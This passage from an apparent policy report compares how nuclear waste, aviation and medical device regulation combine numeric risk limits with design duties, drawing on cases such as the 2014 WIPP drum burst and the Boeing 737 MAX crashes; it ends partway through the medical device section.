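Eleven years later, the EPA's *Criteria for the Certification and Re-Certification of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996) turned "reasonable expectation" into a statistical test for one repository. DOE must run many simulations, each with different values for uncertain quantities, such as how easily water moves through the rock. Each set produces a curve showing the probability of exceeding each level of release. DOE must show with 95% confidence that the average curve meets both parts of the limit. It must also produce enough curves to have a 95% chance of including at least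 one from the most extreme 1%, which takes about 300 if the samples are independent.

The 95% figure reflects only the uncertainty from random sampling. If the model omits a route by which water could reach the waste, all 300 curves will omit it too. The assurance requirements address that kind of error.

### The six assurance requirements

The EPA reasoned that "no matter how promising" the projections looked, there might be major gaps in knowledge of how a repository would behave over thousands of years. It also saw too many opportunities for mistakes and poor judgement in the calculations. It considered setting a much stricter numeric limit instead, but concluded that this might work in theory but could be very hard to implement.

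Each requirement deals with a different way in which the future might not go as planned:

| What DOE must do | What might otherwise go wrong |
|---|---|
| Assume no benefit from guards, maintenance or clean-up after the first 100 years | Later generations stop looking after the site |
| Monitor the repository after disposal | It performs badly and nobody notices |
| Leave the most permanent markers and records practicable | People forget the waste and dig into it |
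| Use different types of barrier, both engineered and natural | One type works less well than expected |
| Avoid places with valuable resources | Drillers or miners break into the repository |
| Keep it possible to remove most of the waste for a reasonable time | A later discovery reveals a mistake that nobody can correct |

The requirement on guards and maintenance mainly limits what the safety calculation can assume. DOE should protect the site for as long as practicable, but its calculation may not assume that this protection reduces releases after the first century. The draft had allowed "a few hundred years", which many commenters considered too optimistic.

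The EPA's draft did not include monitoring. Several commenters, including most of the states that responded, asked for it, and the EPA admitted that it had not considered it. The agency concluded that monitoring for escaped radioactivity would be of little use, because even a poor repository would probably leak nothing measurable for several centuries. Other measurements could reveal problems much sooner. For example, DOE could release a harmless tracer into the groundwater and time its movement, or check whether heat from the waste raised the land surface by the predicted amount.

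The duty to keep waste removable requires only that removal be technically possible, even if it would be expensive and dangerous for workers. The EPA thought that every current design for a mined repository already met this condition. The duty's practical effect was to cast doubt on irreversible methods such as injecting liquid waste into deep wells.

The EPA also softened the duty to avoid sites with natural resources. Its draft would have prohibited sites where people could be expected to explore for minerals. The final rule permits such a site if its advantages compensate for the greater chance of disturbance. Salt formations were the difficult case because they keep groundwater away from the waste unusually well but also attract miners.

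The duty to use several kinds of barrier is the firmest of the six. DOE must include engineered barriers even if it can show that the rock alone would hold the waste. But the rule does not specify how well each barrier must work beyond preventing or "substantially" delaying the movement of water or radioactive material, so a repository could satisfy the duty with one excellent barrier and one mediocre one.

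### What the EPA gave up

The EPA's draft also imposed a duty to keep releases as small as reasonably achievable, even after a repository had met the numeric limit. This is close to the British duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. The EPA accepted that the duty would have added confidence if the projections were badly uncertain, but dropped it because two other agencies' rules already served the purpose. The NRC's Part 60 required very good performance from engineered barriers, and DOE's siting guidelines gave significant weight to projected releases over 100,000 years.

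Those rules applied to spent fuel and high-level waste. The only repository that has opened under Part 191 takes transuranic waste, and the NRC does not license it. The EPA's reasons for dropping the duty therefore did not apply to that repository.

The NRC also argued that the EPA had no authority to issue any of the assurance requirements. A 1970 reorganisation had given the EPA the power to set "generally applicable" environmental standards. The NRC said the requirements were only ways of making sure that a repository met such standards, which was its own job as the licensing authority. It agreed that the numeric limit was not sufficient by itself, so the dispute was about which agency should write the duties.

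Public comments strongly favoured keeping the requirements, and nearly all of the states that commented called them essential. The EPA, which had missed a deadline set by Congress and faced another under a court settlement, agreed to exempt NRC-licensed repositories from the six requirements. In return, the NRC would amend Part 60 to achieve the same aims. The assurance requirements in Part 191 therefore bind only repositories that the NRC does not license, which in practice means those for DOE's own defence waste.

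To protect individuals, by contrast, the EPA added a numeric limit to a set of duties. A repository can meet a limit on total releases and still dangerously contaminate a single well. The draft rule relied on markers, multiple barriers and avoiding sites with natural resources to protect people living nearby. Commenters persuaded the EPA that these were inadequate, and its own analysis showed that someone drinking groundwater close to a repository might receive several rems of radiation a year, dozens of times the natural background. The final rule therefore limited the dose to any member of the public to 25 millirems (0.025 rem) a year for the first 1,000 years.

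### The court case and the 1993 reissue

Several states and environmental groups challenged the rule. In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the federal appeals court for the First Circuit described the assurance requirements as "a kind of practical backup" to the limit on releases. Its objections were to the rule's provisions for protecting individuals and groundwater.

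According to the EPA's summary in *Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for the Management and Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (1993), the court ruled that the agency had not adequately explained why its limits differed from those under the Safe Drinking Water Act, or why protection for individuals should end after 1,000 years. The agency had argued that better engineered barriers would protect individuals for longer but would do little for the population as a whole. The court replied that the individual limit was never meant to protect the whole population. It also found that the public had not received enough notice of the groundwater rules.

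The judges sent all the disposal standards back to the EPA, including the parts they had upheld or nobody had challenged. Congress reinstated those parts in 1992. The EPA then replaced the individual limit with a stricter one, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives as 15 millirems a year for 10,000 years. The limit on total releases and the six assurance requirements did not change.

Congress also excluded Yucca Mountain in Nevada from Part 191 and ordered the EPA to write separate standards for the site, by then the only candidate for the country's spent fuel. That left Part 191 applying mainly to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico.

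### Turning the duties into tests

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) is a set of rooms that DOE has dug in salt about 640 metres below the desert near Carlsbad. According to the EPA (1998), it was the nation's first deep repository for transuranic waste from defence work. The EPA certified it in May 1998, and DOE must document every five years that it still complies.

Part 194, the EPA's criteria for this decision, turns each assurance requirement into something officials can check. DOE must compare possible engineered barriers, from cement to better canisters, and justify its choice. It must monitor the site before and after sealing the shafts. It must show that a future generation could mine the waste back out, although the EPA dropped a proposal to require a removal plan.

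Part 194 also fixes many of the assumptions about what people will do in the future, to limit speculation. DOE must assume that drilling will continue at the surrounding Delaware Basin's average rate over the previous century, and that drillers will not notice the waste and stop. It must also assume a one-in-100 chance each century that somebody will mine the known minerals within the controlled area, which implies about a 63% chance of mining at some point in 10,000 years.

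DOE can receive some credit in this calculation for markers and records. If DOE persuades the EPA that people will understand the warnings, it may assume less drilling and mining, but only for several hundred years, and it may never assume that there will be none. A duty that the EPA created because the estimate was uncertain can therefore lower the estimate. The time limit keeps this effect small, which is sensible because the EPA agreed with its advisers that no rigorous method existed for calculating the right amount of credit.

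EPA went further with the duty to avoid sites near natural resources, which matters at WIPP because the area has oil and potash, a mineral used in fertiliser. Under Part 194, if the performance assessment shows that the repository meets the numeric limit, EPA assumes that the site's advantages compensate for the nearby resources. EPA justifies this on the grounds that the assessment already includes drilling and mining.

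With that provision, the duty no longer works as an assurance duty, because a low enough estimate fulfils it. The EPA originally included the duty in case the estimate was wrong, and how often people will drill over the next 10,000 years is among the least certain parts of the assessment. The agency had some excuse, since the comparison between sites it called for in 1985 was meant to be qualitative, and by 1996 DOE had already built at this one. But the EPA could still have required an argument that did not depend on the performance assessment.

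### A number for each barrier, or one for the whole site?

The NRC has tried two different ways of making sure that a repository has more than one good barrier. Part 60, its original rule for high-level waste, set a number for each of the main ones, as the Federal Register describes:

- The waste packages had to last 300 to 1,000 years with essentially no release.
- After that, the waste could escape from the engineered barriers at no more than one part in 100,000 per year.
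- Before any waste arrived, groundwater had to take at least 1,000 years to travel from the repository to the accessible environment.

The repository also had to meet the EPA's overall limit. The requirements for each barrier are numeric, but they work like design duties, because a repository in excellent rock still needs a container that meets its own requirement. However, the NRC could approve different values for a particular repository.

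A repository could satisfy the rule on release rates and still exceed the overall limit. At the permitted rate of one part in 100,000 per year, about 9% of the waste could leave the engineered barriers over 9,000 years. For long-lived waste such as plutonium, Part 191 allows only about one part in 10,000 to reach the accessible environment. Unless the rock held nearly everything that escaped, releases could be hundreds of times the overall limit. A design could also fail a barrier test while posing very little risk, for instance if its packages lasted only 200 years but water took 50,000 years to reach anyone.

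For Yucca Mountain, the NRC dropped these separate numbers. Part 63, which it adopted in 2001, limits the dose to a person living near the site to 15 millirems a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal. A later amendment added a limit of 100 millirems a year for the period from 10,000 to one million years. DOE must still use both natural and engineered barriers. It has to identify the important ones, describe what each can do and give the technical basis for each description. No individual barrier has to meet a set level of performance.

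Part 63 lets designers focus on whatever reduces the dose most, and it avoids rejecting a safe repository over an arbitrary number. But it also makes the regulator depend far more on one very long calculation. If the model overestimates how well the containers resist corrosion, for example, DOE may accept a weaker site without anyone noticing the mistake. Part 60 would have prevented some errors of that kind, because a site with fast-moving groundwater would have failed however well the containers worked. The NRC's 2026 reactor rule falls between the two, since it sets no number for each layer but bans relying exclusively on one.

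A reasonable compromise would be to set a minimum value for each barrier, well below what a good design achieves, and rely on the overall limit for the rest. That would rule out token barriers without dictating the design. The question cannot be settled from experience, because the government has never built the Yucca Mountain repository.

### The accident of February 2014

On 14 February 2014, about 15 years after WIPP began taking waste, a drum burst underground. DOE's investigators traced the accident to Los Alamos National Laboratory, where workers had packed nitrate salts with a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. Nitrates help other materials burn and the litter was combustible, so the mixture heated up until the drum failed.

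An air monitor detected the release, and the ventilation system began sending the air through filters. Some contaminated air leaked past the dampers and reached the surface unfiltered. More than 20 workers took in small amounts of radioactive material, and the plant accepted no new waste for about three years. Estimated doses to the public were far below the legal limit.

Many accounts repeat the claim that analysts had expected such an accident only about once in 200,000 years. That figure means little without a definition of the accident, which could be any burst drum, a chemical reaction in one drum, or a release of a certain size. The figure also has no role in Part 191, which limits the public's yearly dose while a repository is operating but sets no maximum frequency for accidents.

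If the figure did describe this kind of accident, the chance of one in the first 15 years was about one in 13,000. A flawed analysis is a much better explanation than bad luck. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the analysis had missed something important, and that an accident within 15 years then had a probability of one in ten. The combined probability is one in 1,000, so a flaw is about 13 times as likely as bad luck to be the explanation. The type of accident also suggests a flaw, since analysts listing accident sequences could easily leave out a change of absorbent at a distant laboratory.

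The accident does not show that WIPP will exceed its 10,000-year limit. That limit applies after DOE has filled the rooms and sealed the shafts, when no workers will be underground and no fans will blow air to the surface. Part 191 sets separate yearly dose limits for the operating period, of 25 millirems to the whole body and 75 to any organ. EPA made the same distinction in 1996, when it said that DOE would not have to investigate whether the repository still met the disposal standard after an operational release that had no bearing on that standard.

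The safety cases for the two periods share one weakness, because both depend on knowing what is in the drums. The EPA had allowed DOE to combine samples with "process knowledge", meaning information about how the waste was produced, instead of opening every drum. The accident showed that this information could fail to reveal a dangerous mixture. One badly packed drum probably matters little to the repository's performance over 10,000 years, but the same mistake in thousands of drums could change how much gas the waste produces or how easily it dissolves.

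The filters limited the harm even though nobody had foreseen the cause, as defence in depth should. But the six assurance requirements did not provide that protection, because they apply only to disposal. For the operating period, Part 191 sets dose limits but no design duties, and preventing a drum from bursting was left to DOE's own safety rules.

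## How does aviation certification combine limits and duties?

The FAA's rule on aircraft systems requires catastrophic failure conditions to be extremely improbable, and it also bans single failures that would be catastrophic. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or the people in it, such as losing all control of pitch, whichever faults lead to it. The rule includes the ban even though regulators can check predictions about airliners against many millions of hours of flight, which is impossible for a waste repository. The rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, which covers nearly all the equipment on an airliner, and its current wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

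The ban on catastrophic single failures is in the regulation, whereas the one-in-a-billion figure appears only in the FAA's voluntary guidance. The regulation defines an extremely improbable condition in words, as one that nobody expects to occur during the working life of all aircraft of the type. A manufacturer can therefore propose another way to show that a condition is extremely improbable, but it cannot argue that a low probability makes a catastrophic single failure acceptable.

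### How severity sets the limit

A manufacturer usually starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what each system does, ask what would happen if it stopped working or did the wrong thing, and put each result in one of five classes. The FAA's guidance then gives a limit for each class:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
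| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

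The class also determines how much proof the FAA expects. For a major condition, a comparison with similar equipment and its service record is often enough. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions usually need a detailed, partly numerical analysis. The ban on single failures applies only to the catastrophic class, so it is both a severity-scaled duty and an assurance duty.

The permitted probability of a failure therefore depends heavily on its classification, which the guidance calls "necessarily qualitative". Regulators have also disagreed about the boundaries between classes. Canada's aviation regulator asked the FAA to count any death as catastrophic. The FAA refused, citing its own past practice, industry standards and the European definition, and kept a "relatively small number" of deaths in the hazardous class. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the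 new rule, had defined a small number as one. Under that definition, a failure that would kill one passenger is allowed to be 100 times as probable as a failure that would kill two.

### Where one in a billion came from

The figure goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. According to the FAA's history of the number, British regulators derived it in three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours.
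2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems. The chance of such an accident should therefore be below one in 10 million per hour.
3. Adding up every possible catastrophic failure was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which came to one in a billion per hour.

The FAA still uses the limit derived from the 10% and the 100, although both were rough assumptions. If an aircraft type had 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, and flew 50 million hours in total, the manufacturer should expect about five catastrophic failures. That is hard to reconcile with a definition under which none is anticipated. The FAA says the figures are not goals for accident rates. It has kept them because aircraft designed with these figures, fail-safe methods and engineering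 judgement have had an acceptable safety record.

The FAA also limits how much a calculated probability can prove. It introduced the figures in 1982 to "supplement, not replace" judgement. A calculated probability of one in a billion is not sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen. Even without such experience, a calculation is generally not sufficient by itself, because the data and methods are too uncertain. Component failure rates are so imprecise that the FAA may accept three in a billion as "on the order of" the limit.

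### The ban on single failures

Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures is older than its probability limits. Early engineers assumed that a part would fail and checked that the aircraft would survive. As aircraft acquired more safety-critical functions and more complex systems, it became harder to judge whether the backups were adequate, so the FAA added probabilities to help with that judgment. The EPA's standard for radioactive waste developed in the opposite order, with design duties added because the EPA doubted its numeric limit.

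Designers have to look for common-cause failures, in which one event disables both a part and its backup. Examples in the guidance include burst pressure vessels, leaking fluids, fires, shared power supplies, maintenance errors and sensors that feed several systems. Engineers also examine the aircraft zone by zone to check whether a fault in one piece of equipment could damage others nearby.

The FAA allows very few exceptions. A manufacturer may disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur, but may not use probabilities to show this. The manufacturer may also be able to disregard a failure that would be catastrophic only in weather or operating conditions whose probability is extremely remote.

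The regulation exempts certain hazards from both the limit and the ban, and other requirements cover them instead. For example, the FAA exempts jammed flight controls because it considers numerical probabilities for them impractical. The manufacturer must instead show that the aircraft can fly and land safely with a control stuck in any position it normally reaches. The chance of further failures that would then prevent a safe landing may not exceed one in 1,000. For brakes, a separate rule limits how much a single failure can lengthen the stopping distance. Evacuation equipment is also exempt and has to meet other requirements.

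Some manufacturers want the ban to exempt failures that are improbable enough. The 2024 rule also requires manufacturers to consider how system failures affect the loads on an aircraft's structure. Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator wanted to leave out any single failure that an applicant could show to be extremely improbable. Boeing agreed with the FAA that single failures should be considered however improbable they are. The FAA kept them in, arguing that leaving them out would reduce safety and that it had long refused to accept any single failure as extremely improbable.

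Europe's equivalent structural rule still does not explicitly require manufacturers to consider single failures regardless of probability. But the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has removed a similar exception based on probability from its rule for flight controls. The older rule required an aircraft to survive any single failure "not shown to be extremely improbable". It was not an assurance duty, because a manufacturer could escape it with a low enough estimate. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24*, adopted in January 2020, deleted those words. The FAA's position is safer, because evidence that one part fails less than once in a billion hours nearly always depends on a model that may be wrong.

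### Backups that have already failed

In 1991, a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve that helped control a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. A short circuit combined with the faulty valve to deploy the reverser in flight, and the aircraft crashed, killing 223 people. The FAA used the accident to explain why its rules needed to deal with hidden failures, which can leave an aircraft one fault away from disaster.

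A limit on the average probability does not solve this problem. Suppose that a disaster requires two parts to fail, and that the first can fail without anyone noticing. In the FAA's example, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the first part has already failed, and the second fails once in a million flight hours. Multiplying these gives one in a billion per hour, exactly the limit. Other combinations give the same result, but the 2024 rule does not accept all of them:

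| Chance that the hidden failure is present | Hourly failure rate of the second part | Average risk per hour | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion | No |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | No |

In the first row, one aircraft in ten flies without a working backup, and its passengers face ten times the average risk permitted. The rule excludes this design because the chance of the hidden failure may not exceed one in 1,000. In the last row, very few aircraft have the hidden failure, but those that do would crash after about 1,000 hours on average. The rule excludes this design too, because the risk that remains after the hidden failure must be "remote", or about one in 100,000 per hour. The manufacturer must also show that making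 the system more fault-tolerant would be impractical. The rule could therefore still exclude a design in one of the middle rows if a practical monitor would reveal the hidden failure.

The chance that a part has a hidden failure depends on how often someone checks it. If the part fails on average once in 100,000 hours, a check every 100 hours keeps that chance at or below one in 1,000. Where safety depends on such checks, the manufacturer must make them a mandatory part of maintenance.

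The FAA had proposed applying the one-in-1,000 figure much more widely. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that it would apply even to a hidden failure that could cause harm only in combination with several others. The FAA agreed to limit the figure in the regulation to disasters caused by two failures. An expert group had recommended that approach in 2010. Europe adopted it in 2020 and the United States in 2024, 33 years after the Lauda Air crash.

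### Why does software have no failure rate?

Software does not wear out the way a valve does. A programming error is there from the start and causes trouble only when the right inputs occur. Identical backup computers do not protect against it, because they all contain the same error. Aircraft software can still have a failure rate in principle, since the inputs that trigger an error arrive unpredictably, but a rate low enough to meet the limit is difficult to measure.

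Suppose that a program fails at a constant rate of λ times per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If that probability is below 5%, a failure-free test would be a surprising result. The test therefore rules out such high values of λ with 95% confidence. To find the boundary, set the probability equal to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

A test of 3,000 hours without a failure shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000 per hour. Showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion hours. That is around 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 340 years for 1,000 aircraft. If the program fails during the test, programmers will correct it, but the correction might introduce a new error, so strictly they should restart the test.

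In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a somewhat stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers running ten copies of a system that just met this target would wait about 114,000 years, on average, to see a single failure. Butler and Finelli then examined ways to avoid such long tests.

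One approach was to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove errors, then extrapolate. Butler and Finelli applied this to data from six programs and assumed that the trend would continue until the failure rate reached the target. Finding just the last error that had to be removed would still take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another approach was to have separate teams write different versions of a program and use the majority answer. If three versions each give a wrong answer once in a million runs, and their errors are independent, two of them will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers often find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers gave 27 versions of a program one million test inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than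 they would have if their errors were independent. Using different versions can still improve reliability, but to show that the versions rarely fail together, testers would have to run them for about as long as they would need to test a single program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that someone who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000. Someone could conclude after so short a test that the program will probably last a million hours only if they already believed roughly that before the test. This matters in practice because many faults rarely cause errors. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

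### Development assurance instead of a number

For software, the FAA relies on development assurance, in which developers state what the software must do, check that those requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the finished program meets them. The usual industry standard, DO-178C, has five levels. The highest, for software that could cause a catastrophic failure, has 71 objectives, while the second-lowest has 26. At the highest level, tests must show that every condition in a logical decision can change the outcome on its own.

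DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as how quickly developers find defects. According to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion limit therefore excludes software faults. A manufacturer may calculate the probability that a flight-control computer's hardware fails, but not the probability that its program is wrong.

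Littlewood and Strigini consider it unreasonable to exempt software from numeric requirements when everything around it has them. They also doubt that a good process can provide the missing confidence. Suppose a development method has produced ten programs, all of which met their reliability target. With no other knowledge, the probability that the next one will meet its target is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is far too high for a flight-control system. Even this estimate is too favorable, because nobody has enough operating experience to know that the first ten programs met so strict a target. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that no experiment can establish that a particular method produces software this reliable.

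This is a serious objection to treating the highest level of development assurance as equivalent to a failure rate of one in a billion. It is a weaker objection to the duty itself, because careful reviews and tests find errors even if nobody can convert the result into a failure rate. Airliners' good safety record is some evidence that the approach works, although it also reflects reliable hardware, skilled crews and regular maintenance.

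A different criticism is that regulators give up on numbers too easily. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least some cases. Standards are unlikely to require measurement because it is not practical in every case. A developer who only follows the standard may therefore miss a chance to reduce risk. Butler and Finelli's calculations support part of this argument. They found that testers would need about 16 months to verify a system that receives one input a day, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second, would take more than a million years. A regulator could reasonably require development assurance for both systems and also a measured failure rate for the slower one.

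### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false reading. This activated software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight.

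The ban on catastrophic single failures did not prevent this because Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", a lower class. That class had a much looser probability limit, did not ban single failures, and required less detailed analysis.

Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within about four seconds, counteract it with the ordinary controls, and if necessary switch off the motor that moved the tail. Congressional investigators later reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing also kept the classification when it increased how far MCAS could move the tail, from 0.6 degrees in the original design to 2.5 degrees at low speed.

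The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out other effects of a faulty sensor. The false reading made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. Boeing was counting on the pilots as the safeguard against a sensor failure, but the same failure made their job harder, so the two layers of protection were not independent.

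The FAA's view that nobody can usefully estimate the probability of pilot error made this weakness easier to miss. Once specialists had judged the pilots' response to be reasonable, the analysis could treat it as certain. This in effect set the probability of pilot error to zero, which was less cautious than using an uncertain estimate. If the sensor fails once in 100,000 hours and crews mishandle one such failure in 100, the risk of disaster is one in 10 million per hour, 100 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Even a crude estimate like this would have shown how much depended on the pilots.

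A separate rule required the aircraft to remain controllable after any single failure in its flight controls, however that failure was classified. But this duty also allowed the manufacturer to count on the pilots, as long as they did not need exceptional skill or strength, so both safeguards depended on the same assumption about them.

Boeing changed MCAS to compare the two sensors and stay off if they disagreed substantially. The revised software also activates only once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

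The following month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which, among other reforms, required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA's 2024 guidance, which carries out one of the law's instructions, emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times. Manufacturers should verify that a warning will appear, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. They should also consider what happens if pilots respond late or not at all, and should not rely on pilots as a substitute for adequate design.

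These reforms make it easier for the FAA to notice a bad assumption, but part of the weakness remains. The guidance still allows an analyst to count a pilot's response as successful if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive. A stronger duty would forbid any software that can move the flight controls from depending on one sensor, whatever class the manufacturer assigned. This duty could sometimes require an unnecessary sensor, but on the 737 MAX it would have cost very little because the aircraft already had a second one.

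### Machine learning in aircraft

Conventional development assurance depends on connecting each requirement to the code that fulfils it. This does not work well for a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples. In a network that recognises runways in camera images, no line of code contains the rule for recognising one. Testers could run every line and still not know how the network would perform in fog.

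EASA published its first formal proposal for AI in aviation in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It adds duties covering data and training as well as code. Developers would have to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test the model on data they did not use for training. EASA planned a second proposal to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

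The standards organisations SAE International, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, have been working on a joint industry standard called ARP6983 or ED-324. Its first version focuses on models that stop learning before they enter service. A fixed model is much easier to assess because inspectors examine the same version that will fly. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety similarly distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn during operation.

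As with conventional software, the amount of assurance work depends on how much harm a malfunction could cause. But developers expect a trained model to make some mistakes, and they can measure how often it does. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 test images without a mistake would support an error rate below one in 100,000. The images would have to be representative of real flights and independent of one another, but successive frames from one landing are nearly identical.

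Such tests can support a moderate reliability figure, but not a failure probability close to one in a billion per hour. If a function's failure could be catastrophic, the design of the whole system has to provide the rest of the protection. A manufacturer could add a conventional monitor that rejects implausible outputs, or let the model advise the pilots without controlling the aircraft. A manufacturer that relies on the pilots will need evidence that they can notice the model's errors in time to act.

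## How does medical device regulation combine limits and duties?

Each medical device manufacturer sets its own limits on risk, whereas in aviation the same limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, applies to every airliner. The law also adds duties that can apply even when a device is well within its manufacturer's limits.

The main reason is that medical devices vary so much, from wheelchairs to pacemakers to programs that read X-rays. A one-in-100 chance of a serious complication might be reasonable for an implant that saves most of its users from an early death, but not for a thermometer. The person who bears the risk also usually gets the benefit, unlike someone who lives near a reactor.

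### ISO 14971 step by step

Most manufacturers follow ISO 14971, a risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable levels (ISO, 2019). ISO confirmed in March 2025 that the 2019 edition remains current.

An infusion pump, which pushes a drug into a patient's vein, shows how the process works. The numbers here are invented.

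1. The manufacturer sets its criteria. For example, it might accept less than one death per million treatments from any one hazard, and a higher rate of minor injuries.
2. It identifies hazards, such as air in the tube. A hazard becomes a "hazardous situation" when it threatens someone, as when a bubble moves towards the vein.
3. It estimates each risk. Suppose a large bubble gets past the pump's sensor once in 100,000 treatments, and one such bubble in 50 is fatal. The probability of death is 1/100,000 × 1/50, or one in five million.
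4. It compares the estimate with its criteria. One in five million is within the limit.
5. It controls the risks that need reducing, checks that the controls work, and looks for new hazards that they create.
6. It estimates the residual risk, meaning whatever remains after the controls. Mitigon's *ISO 14971:2019*, a guide from a software vendor, explains what happens if this is still over the limit and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it. The manufacturer must then assess whether the medical benefits outweigh it.

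The manufacturer also judges the residual risk of the pump as a whole and updates its estimates with reports from hospitals once the pump is on sale.

The limit in this process is weaker than a regulator's numeric risk limit, because the company chooses it and can still sell a device that exceeds it if the benefits are large enough. That flexibility makes sense for a risky treatment with no good alternative, but it also lets two companies selling similar pumps apply different limits.

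The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical products, includes a worked example in IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020). A fault could make a device's casing hot enough to burn the operator. Such faults occur 60 times in a billion hours, according to a calculation from a US military handbook on component reliability. The analyst estimates that in one case in three, nobody switches the device off in time. The yearly probability of a burn is therefore:

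60/1,000,000,000 × 1/3 × 8,760 hours ≈ 0.0002

The imaginary company accepts up to 0.0003 per year for a harm of this severity, so the device passes. But the one-in-three figure is a guess about how operators behave. If they failed to switch off the device in 60% of cases, the risk would slightly exceed the limit. A company with a limit of 0.0001 would reject the design even if the one-in-three guess were right.

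Under the IEC standard, a manufacturer that relies on such an estimate to exceed the usual temperature limits must still keep the casing at or below 105°C after a single fault and warn users about the heat. The rule combines a risk limit with duties on a small scale, although the manufacturer sets the risk limit itself.

In Europe, independent inspection companies known as notified bodies examine the manufacturer's evidence for all but the lowest-risk devices. They can challenge a manufacturer's risk limit as too lenient, but they have no official figure to compare it with.

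### Reducing risk "as far as possible"

*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually known as the Medical Device Regulation, sets out its safety requirements in Annex I. Manufacturers must minimise all known and foreseeable risks, and the risks must also be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. A manufacturer must minimise risks even if they are already acceptable.

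Annex I also fixes the order in which manufacturers must choose their controls:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk as far as possible through safe design and manufacture.
2. Where appropriate, add protective measures, such as alarms, against risks that remain.
3. Provide warnings and, where appropriate, training.

For the infusion pump, the manufacturer would first look for a tube and connector that keep air out. It would then add a sensor that stops the pump when it detects a bubble. It could not rely on telling nurses to inspect the tube until it had done both. Without a fixed order, a company might start with the warning, because printing a sentence in a manual costs almost nothing.

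Some requirements in Annex I are plain assurance duties. If a patient's safety depends on an external power supply, the device must have an alarm for power failure, however reliable the hospital's electricity is. Annex I also contains conditional duties. If a part that goes inside the body contains more than 0.1% by weight of certain substances that cause cancer or harm reproduction, the manufacturer must justify this with an analysis of patients' exposure and possible substitutes.

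Many other requirements include the words "as far as possible" or "where appropriate", which leave much more to judgement. Annex I also covers some products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, which have no medical benefit to set against the risk. These products must present no risk, or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection, but the European Union gives no number for that maximum.

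### Must a company reduce a risk that is already acceptable?

Manufacturers and European officials have long disagreed about how far this duty goes. The 2007 edition of ISO 14971 let manufacturers disregard negligible risks, and its guidance discussed reducing risks to as low as reasonably practicable, a test that takes account of cost. But European device law required manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible".

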